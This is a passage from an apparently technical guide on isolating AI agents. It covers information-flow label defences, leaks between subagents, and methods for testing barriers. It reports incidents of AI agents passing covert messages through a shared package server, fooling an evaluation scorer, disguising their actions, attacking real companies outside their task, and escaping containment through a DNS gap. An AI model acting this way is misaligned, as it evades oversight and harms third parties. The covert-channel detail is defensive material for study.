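| Agent not told how FlowSeal works | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker approves everything | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checker blocks everything | 1.3% | 0% |

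The last row approximates how labels would perform without a gatekeeper. Nobody had approved the recipients in these tests, so the agent could send nothing and completed no tasks. FlowSeal's usefulness therefore depends on the checker, a model that can make mistakes. Shim and colleagues prove that no private record can reach an unapproved recipient unless the checker wrongly classifies a message as safe. The proof covers the rest of the system, so all the remaining risk lies in the checker, whose main weakness is paraphrased information.

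In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, one of the attacks obtained 34.7% of the private items from an agent using PrivacyChecker, a defence that only advises the agent, and none from an agent using FlowSeal. The test counted a leak only if a private fact appeared word for word on the Notion page, so it would have missed paraphrased leaks.

FlowSeal doesn't replace FIDES, because Shim and colleagues leave planted instructions to other defences. They did not test FIDES, and they wrongly describe it as leaving enforcement to the model. In the design that Costa and colleagues published, ordinary software checks the labels.

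### Recovering from a blocked action

In a system that only ever tightens the context's label, an agent gradually loses the ability to act. After it has read one untrusted web page, it may be unable to update a trusted database for the rest of the session. APPA, the system that Kravchenko and colleagues built, responds to a blocked call by listing the approved ways to make it possible:

- A person or program with the authority to do so approves that exact call. The approval doesn't extend to any later call.
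- A trusted program removes the sensitive parts, such as names, from the data.
- The agent first completes a required step, such as recording that a contract has legal clearance.
- A temporary copy of the agent reads the problematic data and returns only a short form.

In one example, the temporary copy reads a public bug report and returns a ticket number, plus a severity and a component chosen from fixed lists. The main agent sets this format before the copy reads anything. The format has no room for a paragraph of planted instructions, but a manipulated copy can still report the wrong severity. The copy also inherits the main agent's label. Otherwise, an agent could escape its restrictions by handing a secret to a copy with a clean label.

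APPA also checks what the label would become during a call. Some tools read and send in one step, such as a tool that opens a confidential financial record and emails it to a lawyer. Before the call, the context contains nothing secret, so a check of the current label would allow the email. APPA first adds the record's label, then checks whether the lawyer may read the record.

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes with three models on two benchmarks. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes with APPA's full protection on. The agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model, the benchmark and the instructions. When nothing enforced the policies, 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded on the business benchmark, Bench-Corp. But the episodes repeat just 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be.

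The agent's usefulness depended mostly on the ways it could recover. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks. This fell to 56.5% without the temporary copies and to 35.0% without the list of remedies. No attack succeeded in any of these tests.

The comparison with FIDES is less informative. On Bench-Corp, 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded against two FIDES set-ups that Kravchenko and colleagues configured. They designed this benchmark to exercise APPA's features, and their FIDES policies left out several rules that it tests, such as a rule that a document may be sent only once. On the other benchmark, which they did not create, one FIDES set-up using DeepSeek V4 Flash under standard instructions completed 72.5% of tasks and let through 0.8% of attacks, while APPA completed 64.2% and let through none.

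### Missing labels and loose policies

All of these results depend on the data being labelled correctly. In the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company can't label its data that way because it doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES can fail to protect against leaks and planted instructions in that tool's output. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the software treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so private records from the tool could be sent anywhere and instructions planted in its output would be trusted. Microsoft is asking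 developers whether the software should treat unlabelled data as untrusted instead.

APPA has a safer default because it marks unlabelled data as "unknown" and blocks any sensitive action that depends on the missing label, unless an approved program can supply the label. It still relies on an accurate description of what each tool reads, sends and changes. FlowSeal protects only the records in its register, and in one of the published test conversations it released a health detail that nobody had registered.

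Broad labels can also be wrong. GitHub's server for agents labels files and issues from private repositories as private and trusted, and those from public repositories as public and untrusted. But a private repository may contain text from outside, such as a bug report that an employee copied from a customer's email. Any instructions planted in that email would be labeled trusted.

Correct labels don't help if the policy doesn't use them. Microsoft publishes an example policy for an agent that posts messages in a Teams channel. If nothing untrusted has entered the context, the policy allows any message, even when some channel members aren't permitted to read its contents. It compares the members with the permitted readers only when the context is untrusted, and if they don't match, it asks the user. Costa and colleagues explain that such policies assume a disclosure is intentional if no untrusted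 text has influenced the agent.

That assumption is reasonable for planted instructions but not for overeager or mistaken agents. An agent with nothing untrusted in its context could post the sales figures to the wrong channel, and this policy would allow it. A company that worries about such mistakes should check the recipients against the permitted readers every time, although its employees will then have to answer more questions.

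## Keeping parallel agents and subagents apart

A check on recipients works only when an agent openly sends something to someone. Parallel agents can also pass information through anything that one can change and another can read. In a clean room, pieces of the original could pass this way from the reader to the writer, bypassing the gatekeeper. Such sharing can also make parallel attempts at the same problem less independent than they look.

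### What agents can share without being connected

A developer can find these routes by applying the noninterference definition to one pair of agents at a time, checking whether the second agent would have seen anything different if the first had done nothing. In most systems it would have, for several reasons.

| What the agents share | How information can pass | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
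| Storage, such as a temporary folder | One agent leaves a file and another finds it | Split it: give each agent its own, and delete it after the run |
| Package caches | One agent's downloads are visible to the others | Remove the channel: fill the cache before the run and then freeze it |
| Logs | An agent reads error messages or transcripts from another session | Split access: the harness writes the logs outside the sandbox, where agents can't read them |
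| Repositories | Agents see each other's commits, branch names and comments | Split it: give each agent a separate clone |
| Memory files | Notes from one session load into the next | Remove them, or keep a separate set for each role |
| The orchestrating agent | It reads one agent's report and then instructs another | Record every message, and keep protected material out of its context |
| Public websites | One agent posts something and another finds it | Remove access, or use a saved collection of pages |

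Removing the shared item works best because nothing is left to monitor. Splitting it into private copies uses more resources, since a hundred agents with their own caches will each download the same packages. Recording its use doesn't stop a leak, but it lets someone check later whether two agents that agree had read the same note. Each agent needs its own credential for this, because if they share one, nobody can tell from the record which agent wrote a file.

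A cache can be a channel even if agents can't write to it directly. Many caches fetch a package the first time anyone requests it and keep a copy, so an agent that can list the contents can tell what others have requested. This is like Lampson's example of signalling by opening and closing a file. Filling the cache in advance prevents this because agents' requests then don't change its contents.

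Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes a setting that gives a subagent its own working copy of the project, called a worktree. This stops agents from overwriting each other's edits. But all of a repository's worktrees share one Git history, so an agent can still read whatever another has committed.

Memory can connect agents that never run at the same time. In Claude Code, a developer can give a type of subagent a folder of notes that persists across conversations. With the broadest setting, every subagent of that type uses the same folder in all the user's projects. A "code-reviewer" that studied the original program in one project could therefore bring its notes into the rewrite in another.

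The orchestrating agent, which divides up the work and collects the results, is easy to overlook as a source of leaks because its job is to communicate with everyone. If it starts a reader and then a writer, it sees the reader's report before instructing the writer. In a clean room, the reader should report to the gatekeeper, and the orchestrator should receive only the approved specification.

Public websites are the hardest to split between agents because the developer doesn't control them, as the leftover search pages from BrowseComp showed. Copies are a problem everywhere because a cached result can remain available after an agent loses access to its source, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. A developer who withdraws an agent's permission to read a file also has to find and delete what the agent saved from it.

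### What a subagent receives

A subagent's context is usually fresh, but it isn't empty. In Claude Code, the parent agent writes a message describing the task, and the harness adds several other things:

- the project's instruction and memory files
- a snapshot of the repository's status from the start of the parent's session
- any packaged instructions, called skills, that the developer has assigned to it
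- a list of the other named agents in the session, if the subagent has the tool for messaging them

The two built-in subagents for exploring code and planning changes skip the project's instruction files and the snapshot. Anthropic offers no setting that makes other subagents skip them. If a reader's notes end up in an instruction file, an ordinary writer subagent will receive those notes at startup, even if the parent never mentioned them.

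The subagent also starts in the parent's working folder and gets every tool available to subagents unless the developer specifies a shorter list. A developer should therefore start the reader and the writer as separate sessions in separate sandboxes rather than as two subagents of one parent.

Some subagents, called forks, inherit the parent's entire conversation, which saves explaining the background again. According to Anthropic, Claude can start forks without special configuration in recent versions of Claude Code. If a reader forked itself to write the new code, the writer would get the whole original. The developer can forbid forks with a single rule, and should do so for a clean room. Resuming an old subagent carries a similar risk, because the subagent keeps everything it read before.

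### What a subagent returns, and why auto mode checks both ends

When a subagent finishes, the parent receives only its final message, not the files the subagent read or the commands it ran. The harness saves those in the subagent's transcript, which stays on the same computer for 30 days by default. An agent with general shell access could open it.

In auto mode, the classifier that approves Claude Code's actions also checks handoffs between a parent agent and its subagents. It checks for one problem when the parent delegates a task and another when the subagent returns its result.

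The first problem is one of authority. The classifier compares an action with what the user asked for, but inside a subagent, the parent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. If the parent tells a subagent to delete a shared branch, the deletion looks authorised even if the user never wanted it. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the instruction at delegation, when it can still distinguish the parent's choice from the user's request and can block the delegation.

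A subagent that starts with a harmless task may later read a web page that contains planted instructions. Before the parent sees the result, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did. If it finds something suspicious, the harness still delivers the report, with a warning at the top, so a false alarm doesn't discard useful work. The parent can ignore the warning, but the classifier also checks the parent's own risky actions.

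Neither check would protect a clean room, because both look for dangerous actions, and quoting 50 lines of the original program in a report isn't one. Claude Code also scans subagents' reports for text that imitates the harness's own messages. That scan only marks such text and doesn't look for secrets, so a clean room still needs its own gatekeeper at the handoff.

Zhou and Zhang add that permission to read a document doesn't automatically include permission to give it to another agent. Several of the systems they survey put such limits into a credential that each agent can narrow, but not widen, before passing it on. The credential restricts which files and services a subagent can reach, but not what the parent writes in the task message, so a developer needs a check on the message as well. The developer also needs a way to cancel the credential, because a subagent may keep working after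 its parent has changed the plan.

### Leaks between agents and leaks in the final answer

Most privacy checks examine what a system tells the user. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much these checks miss. They wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business, each with a set of private facts and a list of the ones the task needed. Five models performed every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair, with a coordinator delegating to a worker. They counted a run as a leak if an unneeded private fact appeared.

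| Where the private fact appeared | Share of 4,979 runs |
| --- | --- |
| Single agent: final answer | 43.2% |
| Two agents: final answer | 27.2% |
| Two agents: messages between them | 68.8% |
| Two agents: shared memory | 46.7% |
| Two agents: any of these | 68.9% |

Using two agents made the final answers more private but exposed private facts in many more runs overall. In one workflow that El Yagoubi and colleagues audited, a scheduling agent sent the patient's complete medical record to an agent that only had to verify something, then sent the user a clean appointment confirmation.

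Checking only final answers would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked anywhere. The paper's headline figure, 41.7% of violations, is too low because it is actually the share of all runs in which the answer was clean but a message or the shared memory leaked.

These leaks don't depend on an attacker. Messages between agents leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and in 66.3% to 70.6% of runs with one. The agents passed on their whole context because that was the easiest way to delegate.

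The usual defences did little to reduce leaks in messages inside the system. In a smaller test without attacks, a filter on the final answer cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 1% but left the rate inside the system at 31%. Instructions to protect privacy cut leaks in final answers to 19%, but only reduced those inside the system to 29%.

Moving a simple filter to the messages wouldn't help much either, because 82% of the leaks were paraphrased or otherwise inexact. On a labelled test set, searching for exact patterns found 8% of leaks, and adding a search for names and other structured details raised this to 18%. The full detector, which included a language model, found 93%. A gatekeeper between agents therefore has to check the meaning of the text, as FlowSeal's checker does. For routine tasks, a developer could avoid free text by having the harness fill in a form with fields such as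 a patient's name and preferred times.

This strict standard counts a leak even when both agents work for the same user and nothing reaches an outsider. Some of these leaks may do no harm in an ordinary assistant, but the standard is right for a clean room because the party that must not see the original is also inside the system.

Of the five models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least, in 28.1% of its messages between agents and 3.3% of its final answers, while Mistral Large leaked most, in 96.2% and 47.5%. These models are now old, and newer ones may leak less. But all five leaked more often in messages than in answers, and none of the four agent frameworks that El Yagoubi and colleagues examined had a mechanism for checking messages between agents.

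### Label creep

The software could instead label the private data and stop restricted agents from sending it out. As with a single agent, reading a secret then limits what an agent may do. When a restricted agent messages another, the restriction spreads to the recipient, even if the message had nothing to do with the secret. Over a long task, this spread, which researchers call label creep, can leave most of the agents restricted.

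*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a simulation that used rules for how labels spread and no language models. In the main set-up, five agents shared a task of 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. The researchers marked certain calls as sensitive and measured the share of all calls that either introduced a secret or were made by an agent that had already picked up the label. They treat this share as the loss of usefulness, because a policy might block those calls.

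Some loss is unavoidable because the sensitive calls always count toward it. Gregory and colleagues isolated the effect of the layout by subtracting the loss in an ideal network, where each agent links directly to exactly the agents whose results it needs. The table gives this excess loss for tasks with four sensitive calls, along with the number of links someone would have to monitor.

| Layout | Excess loss | Links with 5 working agents | Links with 20 |
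| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star: every message goes through an orchestrator | about 5 points | 5 | 20 |
| Hierarchy: two managers report to a supervisor | about 4 points | 7 | 22 |
| Ring: each agent is linked to two neighbours | about 3 points | 5 | 20 |
| Fully connected: every agent is linked to every other | about 0 | 10 | 190 |

In a task of 20 calls, five percentage points is one extra restricted call. The star layout is the most prone to label creep because the orchestrator handles every agent's messages, and once a secret has gone through it, everything it forwards carries the secret's label. A main agent and its subagents are usually arranged this way.

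Direct links help because messages don't pick up or spread labels on the way. Across nine layouts, the correlation between loss and density (the share of possible links that exist) was −0.96, where −1 would mean that a denser layout always had a lower loss. Nine layouts is a small sample, but the simulation's rules explain the correlation.

Densely connected agents are harder to monitor. Connecting every pair of n agents takes n(n−1)/2 links, so going from 5 agents to 20 raises the number of links from 10 to 190. Each link is also a place where an agent can share too much, as the agents in *AgentLeak* did. Gregory and colleagues suggest a sparser random network, which needs 70% fewer links on average and which they say can come close to the fully connected one. However, the five-agent example they tested had 7 of the 10 possible links, only 30% fewer.

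When Gregory and colleagues gave the sensitive tools to a few agents instead of scattering them, the total loss fell in every layout. A company could, for instance, let one agent handle all the banking records so that the others never need to see them. The ideal network benefited more than the ordinary layouts, so the gap between them grew. Using more agents also reduced the total loss, since each separate context limits how far a label spreads.

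No layout eliminated the loss, and the researchers conclude that agents also need a safe way to remove labels. The simulation included no such method, and its agents never forgot anything. A real harness can use temporary copies like APPA's, whose restricted context disappears once they return a short form.

### OpenAI's shared package server

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had placed in separate sandboxes organised an attack on Hugging Face. They were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can exploit security weaknesses, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could all reach a server running Artifactory, which stores software packages for agents to install. According to OpenAI, many of the agents had used the same credential for that server.

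Two staff members of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research's chief scientist examined the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They report that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. Many that got stuck looked for a way to cheat and noticed in the server's cache that other agents were fetching packages. One began leaving messages in the cache. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were taking part, and by 13 July about 1,200 had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

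About 700 of these agents joined the attack. They shared login details they had found exposed on the internet and built on each other's results. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents' main aim was apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had impossible tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them would have taken away much of the motive to fool the scorer, but agents could still have communicated through the message board.

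Communication made the agents more capable as well as less independent. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. An evaluator who tests whether one agent can escape a sandbox may therefore underestimate what a thousand agents can do if they find each other.

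The group also changed what its members were willing to do. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they thought it would help the others. So a single note from a cheating agent can affect agents that had not been cheating.

### The warnings in May and June

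The first known note dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a request on the server for a file it couldn't get. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential already let them write files, so they didn't need to break into anything. Later that month, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found agents using the package server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI now concedes that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

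The server failed on 4 July under the agents' activity, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research jobs, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The board was back the next day, with agents writing messages in folder names instead of in files. The repair had closed one way of writing to the server but left the server shared, so any visible change could still carry a message. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know the board existed or appreciate how significant the communication was.

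Cleaning the server couldn't remove what the model had learned either. The agents that set up the new board ran on a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier one. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. In one training run that contributed to this model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this behaviour came from training with an official collaboration tool. Developers who train models to work in teams should therefore expect them to try to communicate with other agents even when they are supposed to work alone.

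The same review found that a small clean room had failed. An agent in training had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It was supposed to work only by sending inputs to a hidden copy and comparing the outputs. Instead, it found a way into the environment that held the hidden copy, took the code and submitted it, and the training process rewarded the agent. Keeping the original on another machine works only if the service between the two machines accepts only test inputs.

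### What agents left behind

Separate runs can also share a server at different times. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the cache, and used it to regain administrator access. The two groups didn't need to exchange messages while running, so a monitor looking for live communication could have missed the connection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that agents could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

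Besides the package server, agents used public Hugging Face datasets and an account on an outside storage service to pass data to one another. Shutting down the server alone would have left those routes open to any agent that had reached the internet.

Records of the communication also need protection. Wijk and colleagues found that agents disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The harness should still record each command outside the sandbox, before the agent's environment can alter it.

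### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It also blocked ExploitGym from running, then removed the package server from that research environment. That last step was the first repair that removed the shared item instead of restricting its use.

OpenAI then announced broader changes:

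- High-risk code runs in virtual machines, which are separate simulated computers, with two independent layers of network controls.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these machines still share.
- Monitors read agents' reasoning during training and evaluation as well as in everyday use, and aim to alert staff within 30 minutes.
- A response plan, still in development, treats unauthorised communication between agents or between runs as a reason to escalate.
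- If responders can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an urgent alert, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last rule would probably have reversed the 27 June decision. OpenAI believes its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

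In OpenAI's early tests, using the instructions and harness from its coding product could reduce models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. Better instructions are a useful addition to isolation but can't replace it, because among tens of thousands of agents a few may still try, and the others can find a single note left on a shared server.

OpenAI has since rebuilt its training environment to work offline and used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, lists communication across isolated tasks among the problems those models found. In its report on the incident, OpenAI said it was also developing tools to halt evaluations quickly across the company and to end them automatically if staff don't respond to an alert. Neither tool would have been enough in June,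 because staff responded and decided not to stop the run.

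## Testing a barrier before relying on it

Developers often learn that a barrier has a flaw only when an agent gets past it. They can find many flaws beforehand, and the easiest test is to check that the restriction exists at all.

### Checking that the restriction is enforced

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Each model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's machine. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the security firm that built the evaluations, had noticed.

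In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and attacked that instead. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised the company was real. In a fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

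The false statement about internet access was worse than no statement, because it gave the models a reason to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up, but by September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was also biased towards finishing the task. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

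A tester can check a sandbox's restrictions by running a short program inside it with the agent's own account and tools. The program attempts everything the agent should be unable to do. It tries to open a website by name and by numeric address, look up a domain name, download a package, and read the protected files and other agents' folders. All of these attempts should fail. The program should also try something permitted, such as contacting the model, because a broken test program would fail at everything and make any sandbox look secure.

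Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model under test look for weaknesses, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape. The test takes place under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model is told to stop and report if it gets out. It may find weaknesses that the author of a scripted check did not think of.

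The same guidance tells evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If a model is falsely told that it has no internet access and then finds an open connection, it may explain the connection away, whereas an instruction not to use the internet would still make sense.

Testing directly whether a route through the barrier is open is much more efficient than waiting for an agent to use it. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and only six involved a break-in. A rehearsal of 300 such runs would have had about a 1% chance of including a break-in, whereas trying once to connect to the internet from one of the misconfigured machines would have exposed the fault.

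### Planting markers

Protected material can still leave a sealed network through openings that a developer left on purpose. To check for this, a tester can plant markers in the material and search for them on the other side. A marker is text that exists nowhere else, such as a random string of 16 hexadecimal digits. A given string has about a 1 in 18 billion chance of appearing by accident in a billion characters of random logs, so one match is close to proof that something crossed.

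Each location should have its own marker, so that a match also shows which location leaked. Suppose a tester puts one marker in the original source code, another in the reader's notes and a third in a shared cache. If only the notes marker appears in the writer's workspace, the writer probably accessed the notes but not the source.

The search for the marker has to cover more than the writer's context, because an agent can copy a file without reading it. It should also include the files in the writer's sandbox, the writer's network traffic and the finished product. Before trusting an empty result, the tester should run the same search on the reader's transcript, which is known to contain the marker, to check that the search can find it.

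Random strings reveal copying but not paraphrase, and most of the leaks in *AgentLeak* were not exact copies. The tester should therefore also plant facts that would survive rewording, such as an invented customer or a harmless constant with an unusual value. If one of these facts appeared on the other side of the barrier, it would be the same kind of evidence as the shared errors in *NEC v. Intel*. The planted facts should look ordinary, and no agent should see the list, because an agent that recognises a marker can delete it and pass on everything else.

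For credentials, the best marker is a working password to an account that nobody uses. Any login to that account raises an alarm, even if the password leaked by a route the tester never thought to search. Markers can also show whether a file was used to train a later model. If the model can complete a random string from its first half, the file containing that string was almost certainly in its training data.

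### The swap test

Markers detect only the pieces of a secret that the tester chose to mark. The swap test checks for any influence from the secret by applying the definition of noninterference to real runs.

1. Prepare two secrets that ought to make no difference on the other side. In a clean room, these could be two versions of the original program that behave identically but have different internal names and structure, so that both should lead to the same approved specification.
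2. For each run, toss a coin to decide which secret to use, and keep everything else the same.
3. Give an observer everything the writer could see, including file names, error messages and timings.
4. Have the observer guess which secret was in use, and count the correct guesses.

The observer can be a person, a language model or a small statistical program. It may first study some labelled runs, which don't count towards the result. The coin tosses matter because a tester who ran all of one version on Monday and all of the other on Tuesday might detect only a change in network speed.

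If nothing gets through, the observer is guessing and should be right about half the time. Suppose it is right in 61 runs out of 100. The chance of getting at least 61 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is

p = P(X ≥ 61) ≈ 0.018

This is the one-sided p-value, about 0.02. A result this high would be unusual without a leak, so the tester should look for the cause. (It does not mean that there is a 98% chance of a leak, which would also depend on how likely one was before the test.)

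Even a leak this small matters when the secret stays the same from run to run, because an observer can combine its guesses. If the true rate is 61% and the errors are independent, the majority guess over 101 runs will be right about 99% of the time. A result of 61 correct guesses out of 100 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 51% to 70%.

A tester who tries many observers and reports only the best one will sometimes find a leak that isn't there. If 20 independent observers each guess at random on 100 two-way choices, there is about a 30% chance that at least one gets 61 or more right. The tester can correct for this by retesting the best observer on fresh runs.

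A score near 50 is only weak evidence that the barrier works. If the observer's true rate is 55%, a test of 100 runs will reach the usual 5% significance level only about a quarter of the time. Detecting such a leak four times out of five takes a little over 600 runs. A better observer or a different pair of secrets might also reveal a leak that this test missed. Including pairs that differ in obvious ways, such as length, is useful because those differences easily show up in timings and file sizes.

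### What no failures in n trials shows

Many tests of barriers end with no failures at all. How much this proves depends on the number of trials. If each run has a chance p of leaking, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this equal to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

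The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. This value of p is the 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the chance of a leak per run |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,320 | 0.23% |
| 70,000 | 0.004% |

The third row matches APPA's 1,320 episodes without a successful attack. If repeats of the same task design always had the same outcome, those episodes would count as only 44 independent trials, one per design, and the bound would be 6.6%. The right bound is probably between that and the figure in the third row. Anyone quoting a bound should therefore give the number of distinct tasks as well as the number of runs.

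The bound also applies only to runs like those tested. A new attack designed by someone who has studied the barrier is not a random draw from the tested attacks, so no number of clean trials bounds its chance of success.

### Small chances over many runs

A low rate per run can still make a leak likely. With a 0.1% chance in each run, the chance of at least one leak in 1,200 independent runs is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

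A test of 1,320 clean runs can't rule this out, because its upper bound of 0.23% is more than twice as high. At 0.23% per run, the chance of at least one leak in 1,200 runs would be about 94%. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 5%, a tester would need about 70,000 clean runs. Few developers can run that many for every barrier, so it is usually better to remove a route than to measure how often agents use it.

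The calculation assumes that runs are independent, which is often false. Opus 4.7's four break-ins all happened in the same evaluation and hit the same company, because the runs shared one open connection and one badly chosen name. Companies can share faults too. Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, notes that Anthropic's incidents and similar ones at Meta were all tied to testing by Irregular. Because they used the same supplier, the two companies had not tested independent barriers.

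A shared fault makes leaks come in clusters. Suppose one in every thousand batches of 1,200 runs has an open connection, and every agent in that batch uses it. The average rate is still 0.1% per run, but the chance of at least one leak in a given batch is 0.1%, rather than the 70% it would be if runs leaked independently. When a leak happens, though, it involves all 1,200 agents. A company that can survive a single leak but not a thousand should worry more about shared faults than independent ones.

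Agents that look for gaps break the assumption in another way, because the chance of a leak grows with their effort. An agent that fails ten times may use what it learned to choose a better eleventh attempt. If agents can also share what they find, as they did on OpenAI's package server in July 2026, the first success can raise every other agent's chance of success to nearly 100%. A developer who plans to run a thousand agents together should therefore test a large group together, in an environment where getting through the barrier does no harm.

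### When a test result expires

A test result describes one model working with particular tools for a certain length of time. Changing any of these can make it worthless.

A new model can behave better or worse than the last. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The drop is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the newer models acted only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated. A more capable model may also find routes that its predecessor missed, so the old barrier may not hold even if the new model is less willing to attack.

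Longer runs give an agent more chances to leak information. If 300 one-hour runs produce no leak, the upper bound on the risk is 1% per hour. Over a 30-hour run, the chance of a leak could then be as high as 26%, even if the risk stays the same from hour to hour. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Long runs can also bring out new behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests.

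| What changed | Tests to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| The model, including further training of the same model | All of them, with the new model trying to escape |
| The length of a run or the number of agents | Trials at the new length and group size |
| A tool, credential or network permission | The check for open routes, then markers and the swap test for whatever the new tool can reach |
| The form of the specification or the gatekeeper's instructions | Markers and the swap test |
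| Nothing that anyone knows of | The check for open routes, before every run |

The check in the last row is worth running because it takes seconds and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular knew that the connection was open.

### OpenAI's continual testing

OpenAI had to repeat its tests sooner than it expected. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the July incident were insufficient. On 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numeric addresses, and used the gap to ask an outside chatbot a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown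 then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and in November it published its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training runs offline behind three layers: a sandbox that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine, and a boundary that cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these layers or reach the internet.

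Using agents to attack the barrier is a good way to keep test results from going out of date, because the attackers improve whenever the models do. The agents have also found real weaknesses. In October, OpenAI listed escapes from hardened virtual machines and previously unknown paths to the internet among the agents' findings.

When such a team stops finding gaps, the reason is hard to know. There may be none left, the team may have given up too early, or all its members may have the same blind spot. A misaligned model might also find a gap and deliberately not report it. The 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the team searches for gaps rather than trying attacks at random. OpenAI could measure the team's ability by opening some gaps on purpose and counting how many it reports. If it reports only three out of ten, it has probably also missed gaps that nobody planted.

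The tests cover only models in research. When OpenAI's staff start using a model for everyday work, it leaves the sandbox and can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk and relies less on isolation afterwards. A clean result in the training environment is very little evidence of what the model could leak once staff are using it.

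### Testing the alarm and the stop

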